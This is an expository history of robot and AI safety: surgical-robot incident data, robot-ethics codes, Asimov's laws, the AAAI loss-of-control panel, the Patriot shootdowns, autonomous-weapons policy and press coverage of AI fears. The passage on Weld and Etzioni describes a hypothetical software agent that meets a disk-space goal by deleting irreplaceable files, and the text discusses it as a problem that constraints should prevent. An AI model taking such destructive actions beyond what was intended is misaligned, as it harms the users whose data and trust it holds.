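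The 144 deaths are not a count of people killed by robots, because a patient may die during or after robotic surgery from the illness, a surgeon's mistake or a complication that would have happened anyway, and short reports often don't give enough detail to tell which. The rate of adverse events was 2.2 times as high in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynaecology and urology. Surgeons in the first group had less practice with robots, but many of their operations were also riskier to begin with. A fair test would compare similar patients having the same operation with and without a robot.

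Missing reports, by contrast, make the figures too low. Hospitals and manufacturers have to recognise an event, connect it with the device and report it before it is counted. If they reported only one injury or death in ten, the true rate would be over 800 per 100,000 operations. Nobody can work out the real fraction from the database, because it leaves out unreported cases.

Later studies have the same difficulty. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports about robot-assisted hip replacements between 2017 and 2021. Hardware failure during surgery made up 55.7% of the events in these reports. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) found 31 complications since 2014 that they attributed to robotic staplers and that needed at least drug treatment. They could not calculate a complication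 rate because they did not know how often surgeons had used the staplers.

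## How robot ethics became a professional field, 1990 to 2012

The factory safety rules of the 1980s dealt with distances, switches and padlocks, and engineers could write them without a theory of ethics. Novelists did most of the writing about moral questions raised by robots. From 1993 on, computer scientists, roboticists and philosophers took up these questions, and by 2012 the subject had technical papers, regular conferences, textbooks and several codes of conduct, none of which were legally binding.

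### Clarke on Asimov's laws as engineering rules

Isaac Asimov's laws were the obvious place to start, since many engineers already knew them. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) used Asimov's stories to test whether such rules could reliably control real machines, and found several reasons to doubt that they could.

The wording of Asimov's laws is vague. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because the robot is much stronger than the person giving the order. The term "human being" is riskier, since whoever programs the definition decides whom the robot protects. A robot also needs judgement to follow the laws. In his first robot story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law forbids both hurting her and leaving her there, so the robot has to compare the two harms, usually from estimated probabilities.

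The laws can also fail when their wording is clear. In another story, one robot obeys an order to add a chemical to a glass of milk, and a second robot serves the milk without knowing this. Neither robot knowingly harms anyone, but the drinker dies. Clarke added a case in which an attacker disables a robot security guard by ordering it to wait.

Someone would also have to check that every robot contained the laws and that nobody had altered them. Clarke thought it impossible to devise effective tests of this kind for complex military systems in hostile conditions.

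He tried to repair the laws by adding ones that the stories seemed to need, such as a rule that no robot may help build another robot that isn't subject to the laws. Each addition created more terms to interpret, and he concluded that any set of laws would probably have some of the same weaknesses. He thought the laws might work better as guidelines for the people who design and maintain machines.

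Asimov wrote these stories to make the laws fail, so the stories can't show how often real rules would fail. But one convincing failure is enough to show that a rule is incomplete. Clarke also predicted that any official attempt to write such laws would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

### Weld and Etzioni's attempt to define harm

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to write rules that a computer could follow. The rules were meant for "softbots", programs that carry out computer tasks for their users. In one example, a user asks a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

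They defined two kinds of constraint. Let C be a condition worth protecting, W₀ the state of the world when the user gives the order, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the program's n actions. Then:

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must stay true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

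A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, as Asimov's First Law overrides the Second. But the order overrides a restore constraint, because restore constraints only cover tidying up, such as recompressing a file after reading it.

Suppose the protected condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The softbot considers deleting a paper that has no copy. Before adding any action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with each constraint, and here it finds a conflict. It then has four possible responses:

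1. It can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because the paper exists.
2. If the action has the harmful effect only in some circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances don't arise. This fails because deletion always removes the file.
3. It can satisfy the constraint in another way, here by copying the paper to tape first.
4. It can reject the action and look for another way to free space.

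If the tape drive is broken and there is nothing else to delete, the softbot should refuse the user's request.

Each comparison is quick, but the search for a safe plan may take much longer than the search for any plan, and may never end. The method also assumes that the program knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a program tidying one person's files at night, but unrealistic for Weld and Etzioni's other example, a robot mending a busy road. They listed this limitation among the problems still to solve.

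Weld and Etzioni also left out most of the First Law's ban on harm through inaction. A program that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint because it changes nothing. They suspected that a program that tried to protect users from themselves would be extremely annoying and might neglect its work to keep checking for danger.

Where the assumptions hold, the planner is a real advance on Asimov because it guarantees that its plan violates no dont-disturb constraint. It doesn't guarantee that the plan will satisfy every restore constraint, because it drops any tidying it can't find a way to do. The guarantee also covers only listed harms, so the earring in the robot vacuum cleaner would be safe only if someone had included jewellery in the list.

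Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. The organised field began ten years later, mainly among roboticists in Italy and Japan.

### Fukuoka, Sanremo and the roadmap

In January 2004, Gianmarco Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica and several other Italian institutions held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. According to *Robotics Rights and Ethics Rules* (2018), the organisers invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as roboticists. The next month, a World Robot Declaration in Fukuoka, Japan, predicted that the next generation of robots would live alongside people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society (Tzafestas, *Roboethics*, 2018). These predictions placed no duties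 on manufacturers.

Veruggio's roboethics roadmap, which a European research network published in 2007, was more practical. In it, he asked scientists from different cultures to discuss and monitor the effects of robots already in use. The roadmap was not binding, but it gave researchers a list of subjects to work on. The European Union also funded the ETHICBOTS project (2005–2008), whose subjects, according to Capurro, included machines combined with human bodies, military uses and people's emotional bonds with robots.

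Tzafestas lists nine meetings on robot ethics between 2004 and 2012. No accident seems to have prompted them, whereas Japan's factory rules of 1983 followed Kenji Urada's death. A more likely reason is the spread of robots outside factories. Total sales of personal and domestic robots reached 7.2 million by the end of 2009, and these robots worked among people with no safety training. Research money probably helped too, since funded projects have to hold workshops and publish. The meetings are therefore good evidence that the field was established, but not that many roboticists were alarmed.

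### Moral machines or responsible people

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked engineers to consider building moral decision-making into robots. They distinguished operational morality, where the designers and users make all the moral choices, from functional morality, where the machine makes some moral judgements itself. Tzafestas writes that designers can no longer predict what a robot with functional morality will do. Such a robot might cope with a situation nobody had planned for, but it also carries the risk Norbert Wiener had warned about in 1960, that people may not learn what a machine is going to do until it is too late to stop it.

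Textbooks soon appeared. The Cambridge anthology *Machine Ethics* reprinted Clarke's paper as *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, followed by a chapter on why the laws are an unacceptable basis for the field. Other chapters proposed machines based on Kant's ethics or on lists of duties.

Murphy and Woods (2009) argued in *Beyond Asimov* that rules for robots should be addressed to people rather than robots, because no technology can guarantee the right action at the right time in every situation. Their revision of Asimov's first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

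Robin Murphy, who worked on rescue robots, challenged Asimov's laws of robotics because people were treating them as a serious framework for discussing how humans and robots interact. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), she reported that the article challenging the laws had already brought hate mail.

Governments and public bodies also preferred to direct their guidance at people rather than robots. In 2007 South Korea announced a Robot Ethics Charter, a planned set of ethical guidelines for manufacturers and users. It was to cover both harm by robots and people's mistreatment of them. Because these were guidelines, they would not have carried penalties.

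In September 2010 two British research councils, which fund engineering and the humanities, brought together a group of experts who wrote five principles of robotics:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
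3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The councils offered these principles to inform debate, not as law. The second and third mostly refer to duties that existing law already imposed. The $10 million verdict against Litton in 1983 had put more pressure on a manufacturer than any of these codes could.

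Not everyone accepted the principle that people are responsible for what computers and robots do. In one set of interviews by the researchers Friedman and Millett, 21% of computer science undergraduates consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Andreas Matthias had also raised a serious philosophical objection. He argued that when a robot learns, its programmer can no longer foresee or fully test what it will do, so it is unfair to blame the programmer for the resulting harm. In most such cases, he thought, nobody is responsible, and insurance should cover the damage.

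Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini replied to Matthias in a 2006 journal issue on ethics and robotics, arguing that responsibility doesn't require full control. Parents who fail to supervise their child properly can be liable for harm the child does, even if they didn't cause or foresee the particular act. This answers Matthias where someone has been careless, but not where everyone took proper care and the robot still learned something dangerous. In that case the fifth British principle would identify someone to pay the victim, but that person might have done nothing wrong.

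Tasioulas (2019) criticised lists of principles in general in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the principles he examined were close to truisms, and others avoided controversy only by being vague. He took his examples from a 2017 list, but the Fukuoka declaration has the same fault, which Clarke had predicted. The British principles are more specific, particularly on deception and identifying a responsible person.

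### The AAAI panel on loss of control

AI researchers held the most prominent professional discussion of losing control. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties and consider whether guidelines or policies should limit what autonomous systems do.

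The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures held its workshop at Asilomar, California, in February 2009 (Wallach and Allen, 2009, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 paper on softbots, also took part. The panel worked in three groups (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). One studied near-term opportunities and concerns, a second studied more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third studied the legal and ethical problems of machines that perceive, learn and act.

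In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines; a coming "singularity", a point after which such progress would transform human life; and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why experts were comfortable. But it also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, so that fewer of them would surprise people.

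The two recommendations are compatible, since it can be worth studying an unlikely disaster. The scepticism is harder to assess because the interim report gave little of the reasoning behind it. The participants knew the systems of 2009 as well as anyone, and none of those systems came close to escaping human control on a large scale. That is weak evidence about much more capable future systems. AI researchers also had an interest in reassuring the public about their field, though that doesn't show they were wrong.

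*Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a commentary printed with the 2012 reprint, was also calm in tone. Horvitz and Selman predicted that a growing number of people would work on the issue anyway, mostly for positive reasons. Horvitz himself continued this work by starting a study of AI's effects that is meant to last a hundred years.

### Divided opinion among roboticists

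The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to the two days of debate at Sanremo and described three attitudes among roboticists. Some were not interested in ethics because they regarded their work as purely technical. A second group cared about near-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions and help old people. A third group was concerned with the long term, meaning global effects such as the gap between industrialised and poor countries. Few of the long-term worries at Sanremo resembled those at Asilomar, so a survey that asked researchers about "long-term risks" would have combined two different kinds of concern.

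Cerqui's account shows that professional opinion was divided, but not which view was most common. She didn't count how many people held each view, and roboticists with no interest in ethics were unlikely to attend a symposium on it.

Some roboticists took no interest in ethics, and there was a case for their position. On this view, engineers should build what they promise, obey the law and leave the rest to public debate. Someone who designs a motor controller usually can't know whether it will end up in a wheelchair or a weapon. Engineers also have no special authority to decide what society should allow, and voters can't remove the members of a robotics workshop for making bad rules, as they can legislators. Tasioulas, who opposes indifference to ethics, worries that codes written by industry may displace laws made democratically.

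The argument is convincing for broad questions, such as how many jobs to automate, but much weaker for hazards that only the designer can notice. A legislature can't forbid a gap between a robot and a pole if it doesn't know about it. Even a choice that looks technical, such as which files a softbot must never delete, depends on a judgement about what matters to other people.

### Williams and Elzway on the missing history

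Williams and Elzway (2026) argue in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* that writers on robot ethics usually reduce the history of robotics to a few familiar items, such as *R.U.R.*, Asimov's laws and Unimate, the first industrial robot. They say these items lose much of their importance when separated from the culture, international politics and economy of their time. They want roboticists to study why people developed robots in the 1950s, and they compare those motives with today's ethical concerns.

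Salem Elzway's historical research suggests what is missing. Hagley's *Arms of the State* describes how government policies on military power and economic productivity helped shape industrial robots between 1940 and 1980. In Hagley's *The Military Industrial Robot Complex* (2021), Elzway calls the "military-industrial complex" central to this history, although the term rarely appears in the archives. Most of the evidence is in dull documents such as procurement regulations and accounting standards.

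The criticism fits much of the early literature. Clarke, Weld and Etzioni, and Murphy and Woods all began with Asimov and asked how a robot or its designer should behave. None started by asking who was paying for robots and why. The British principles show why that matters, because they called robots tools but made an exception for national security, which covers the military, one of the technology's oldest customers.

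A robot's origins don't settle how people should use it now, however. A welding arm developed with military money can still spare a worker from burns and fumes. History is more useful for showing who made the decisions and whose interests they left out. Some engineers now raise that question themselves. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a technical review, has an ethics section on who should decide how robots develop, as well as on unemployment, war and whether kicking a robot dog reveals cruelty in a way that kicking a robot vacuum cleaner does not.

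## Armed robots since 2003 and the promise of human control

Ten months before the Sanremo symposium on roboethics, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British jet as it came in to land. Patriot is an air defence system with a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies what the radar detects. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, so it fits the definition of a robot at least as well as a factory arm does. Soldiers supervised Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, but within two weeks the system had killed three allied airmen.

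### The Patriot shootdowns

The jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two, returning from Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's equipment for answering electronic identification requests had failed, probably without warning to the crew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had poor information about what else was in the air.

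The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The second accident happened after commanders had added a safeguard. According to *Patriot Wars*, by the army psychologist Hawley (2017), they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before someone had taken a second look. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and apparently didn't know or had forgotten that in automatic mode this would make the first available launcher fire. The order launched an interceptor, although nobody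 had decided to shoot. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Both weaknesses were already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that the operators' training never covered this. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

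American Patriot batteries fired on 11 targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in every 20,000. The first rate shows how far a crew could trust an alarm, and the second shows how much danger a pilot faced. Both follow from the scarcity of real targets, since only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. If the computer mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms along with nine real ones, so about four alarms in five would be false. In a mass missile attack, nearly every alarm would be real. The largely automatic procedure and the habits the crews had learned suited that kind of war rather than this one.

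The Army later added checks before firing and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened their training. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at a training exercise in Lohatla, South Africa, swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. A *Wired* headline called the gun a "robot cannon", and early reports suggested a possible computer fault. The official inquiry instead blamed a sheared pin in the mechanism that turned the gun.

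The accident therefore has more in common with the factory deaths than with the Patriot shootdowns. The soldiers were not mistaken for a target, and better judgement by a computer or an operator would not have helped once the pin had broken. Physically limiting where the gun could point and keeping people out of its reach might have helped.

### Arkin and Sharkey on the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. Arkin argued that a robot feels no fear or anger, and that it can hold its fire until it is sure because it doesn't need to protect itself. He designed an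 "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the robot's orders. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or no order requires it.

Like Weld and Etzioni's softbot planner, the governor depends on a correct description of the situation. A governor in the Kuwait battery would probably have approved the shot at the Tornado, because the rules allowed the crew to fire on an incoming missile and the computer had classified the jet as one.

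Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected mainly that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and he argued that better cameras wouldn't be enough. The law defines a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to encode. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a fighter trying to surrender, and the difference is his intent. Proportionality is harder still. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but nobody has a common unit for the two. Sharkey thought this judgment required a responsible human commander.

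Arkin and Sharkey were partly talking about different times. Arkin accepted that the robots of the day could not do what he proposed, while Sharkey doubted that anyone could promise they ever would. Image recognition has improved enormously since, which weakens Sharkey's point about sensors much more than his point about intentions. Arkin's survey shows that soldiers behave badly, but it can't show that robots would behave better. A remote operator may also be a fairer comparison than a frightened soldier, because the operator, like the robot, is in no physical danger.

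A trial could settle some of this. Soldiers, remote operators and machines would judge the same staged encounters, and the organisers would know who was a civilian. If the soldiers wrongly fired in one encounter in 1,000, a machine would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot for the upper limit on its error rate, by the rule of three, to be as low. The result might not last, because an enemy would learn what the machine took for a civilian and dress accordingly. Judgements of proportionality have no known correct answers, so a trial could measure only whether a machine agrees with experienced commanders and military lawyers, who may not agree with one another.

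Some objections don't depend on how well the weapons perform, so no trial could refute them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies crosses a moral line, however much the technology improves (KIOS, *Killer robots*, 2026). People can also defend human judgement without thinking soldiers are very accurate. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues for it in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), starting from a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan.

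### How the opposition organised

Sharkey, Peter Asaro and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The issue reached a much wider public in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, had earlier helped to secure the treaty banning landmines.

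In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had signed it when it came out, and thousands of researchers signed later. The signers predicted that such weapons would arrive within years, not decades, and become cheap enough for terrorists and warlords to buy. They also feared that the weapons would turn the public against AI in general. Most of this argument would hold even if every weapon did exactly what its owner wanted, so it isn't mainly about loss of control.

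*Losing Humanity* appeared nine years after the Patriot deaths and five years after the South African accident, which suggests that organised advocates did more than accidents to raise concern. The letter is good evidence that many researchers were worried, but not that most were.

### Two promises about human control

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Department of Defense issued its own policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot well.

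The promise is weaker than it may sound, because "appropriate" has no fixed minimum and a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, one of its officials, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. On 16 September, after that deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive.

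The campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", came from the British organisation Article 36 in 2013. It usually means that a person understands the target and its surroundings, has time to think, and can stop the attack. This is a more demanding standard, but governments have not agreed on how much information or time it requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) supports a treaty that would ban weapons without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people.

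The Tornado case shows the difference between an appropriate level of human judgement and meaningful human control. Commanders had chosen to deploy the battery and the crew chose to fire, so the Pentagon could argue that people had exercised an appropriate level of judgement. It would be hard to call the crew's control meaningful, since they had a minute to decide, were working from a wrong classification, and had been trained in a way that discouraged doubt. An older American requirement for "positive human control" had a similar problem. Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined it, and that developers thought they had met it if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

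### Automation bias

Both promises assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, makes that less likely. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it, missing events when it failed to point them out. They also followed its wrong advice when other gauges, which they knew to be always correct, contradicted it.

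The students were not soldiers, and a classroom simulation is a poor imitation of war, but Hawley found the same habits in Patriot crews. He thought it unfair to blame the operators, because they had done what the Army taught them.

The bias also varies between people. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in 2024 in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience tended to trust it too much, and those with more were less prone to either error. This suggests that training could help, though the participants were ordinary adults who were not under the pressure that the Patriot crews felt.

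Training doesn't solve the problem of keeping operators attentive. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Safety drivers in driverless cars later faced a similar task. Hawley came to doubt that anyone could do the operator's job reliably, and concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

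Armies could test whether supervision works by slipping wrong recommendations into exercises and counting how many the operators catch. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that people catch. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still go ahead is then

e × (1 − c)

If a machine is wrong one time in ten and its operators catch half the errors, one recommendation in twenty leads to a mistaken attack. If the operators approve everything, they catch no errors and add no safety. A rule that a human must press the button doesn't guarantee that operators will catch any particular share of errors. According to Military Times, Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told American lawmakers in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control.

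### Autonomy in recent wars

Much of the public evidence about recent wars concerns software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers were right, c was very low even though a human approved every attack. Outsiders cannot examine the records that would show who was right.

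Lavender does not fire anything, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should include software that selects targets. The case for this is strong where people approve nearly everything the software proposes, because the software is then choosing the targets.

The evidence on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves is poorer. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that a drone might have done so in Libya the year before, but it did not establish that the drone was working autonomously or that it killed anyone. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists believe such drones have struck in some recent conflicts, though not widely. KIOS describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous,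 with humans still remotely in control. It also reports a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, which counts deaths whether or not a person was steering the drone.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that public information often doesn't reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack. A wrecked drone may not show which mode it was in, and armies have reasons both to exaggerate their technology and to hide it. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate because both the number of autonomous attacks and the number of mistakes are uncertain.

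American policy is moving towards less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the doctrine now describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future, but the official's assurance would then cover only current systems.

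In a small outside check, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon's ability to learn from mistakes has also shrunk. In May 2026 its inspector general found that it had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a platform for managing the data.

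### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to separate talks in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

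UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In September a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with those elements. KIOS reports that Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

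Early on 21 November the members settled on two more years of work. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

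## Press coverage and opinion polls from 1986 to 2021

While campaigners were organising against autonomous weapons, newspapers were writing more about artificial intelligence and Europeans were growing warier of robots. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of coverage in one American newspaper, and Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel compared three surveys of the European Union. Both pairs measured these changes far more carefully than anyone had measured the automation scare, and both found that specific fears had grown while overall views stayed favourable.

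### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes or fears it expressed, using a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs that had little to do with AI, grouped the rest by article, and divided each year's count by the number of articles the paper published that year.

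Coverage fell after 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995, during the "AI winter", when funders and customers lost patience with programs that had not done what their makers promised. The complaint that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988. Low coverage in the early 1990s is therefore poor evidence that people thought the machines were under control, since journalists had little reason to worry about losing control of programs that could barely recognise objects.

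The newspaper linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, when its coverage of AI was near its lowest, so fiction alone did not keep the subject in the news. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess became one of the topics most closely tied to AI. But coverage began to climb steeply only in late 2009, so the match did not start a lasting rise.

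Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds grew more numerous after 2009. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control has more than tripled since the 1980s. Articles that expected AI to harm employment also became much more common, while those that expected it to improve work became rarer.

The overall tone of press coverage can stay the same while a particular fear becomes more common. Suppose a hypothetical newspaper prints 100 articles on AI in one year, of which 60 are optimistic, 25 are pessimistic and 2 mention loss of control. Years later it prints 400, of which 240 are optimistic, 100 are pessimistic and 24 mention loss of control. There are still 2.4 optimistic articles for every pessimistic one, but the share mentioning loss of control has tripled from 2% to 6%, and a regular reader sees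 the idea twelve times as often.

### How far to trust the count

The finding about loss of control is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Most of them must be recent, because both the number of AI articles and the share expressing this fear rose. Very few can therefore be from the 1980s, and a handful of mistakes among those would substantially change the "more than triple" figure.

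Mistakes were likely because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three readers marked it. They tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI. When one reader was enough, 81% of the marked paragraphs really expressed the fear. Requiring two readers removed every false alarm but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the one-reader rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were false. A constant error rate would not create a rise by itself, but the rate may have changed as the articles did. The category also included scenarios from films such as *Ex Machina*, so a film review could count as a worry.

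The *New York Times* is also only one newspaper, and its readers are better educated than most Americans. Fast and Horvitz therefore trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. Mentions of loss of control rose there too. This is some evidence that the fear was not confined to one newsroom, but the posts don't go back far enough to confirm the comparison with the 1980s, and people on Reddit often discuss recent news.

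The choice of search terms also affects the counts. Fast and Horvitz looked at the newspaper's short summaries of articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. In the 1950s the "robots" were mostly missiles, and in the next two decades they were mostly spacecraft. They found no articles from before the early 1980s that expressed concern about AI taking jobs. Americans had worried about machines taking jobs in the early 1960s, but they called it automation, so a count based on these search terms would have missed that scare entirely.

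Other researchers have found a similar pattern, though often in the same newspaper. Korneeva and Salge analysed 2,543 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020 and found that the tone was mostly positive and changed little. They put the sharp increase in coverage in the mid-2010s, several years later than Fast and Horvitz did. For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (2022), Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen read 1,039 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, published from 1985 to 2020. They also found more optimism than pessimism, and the pessimistic articles paid increasing attention to ethical problems.

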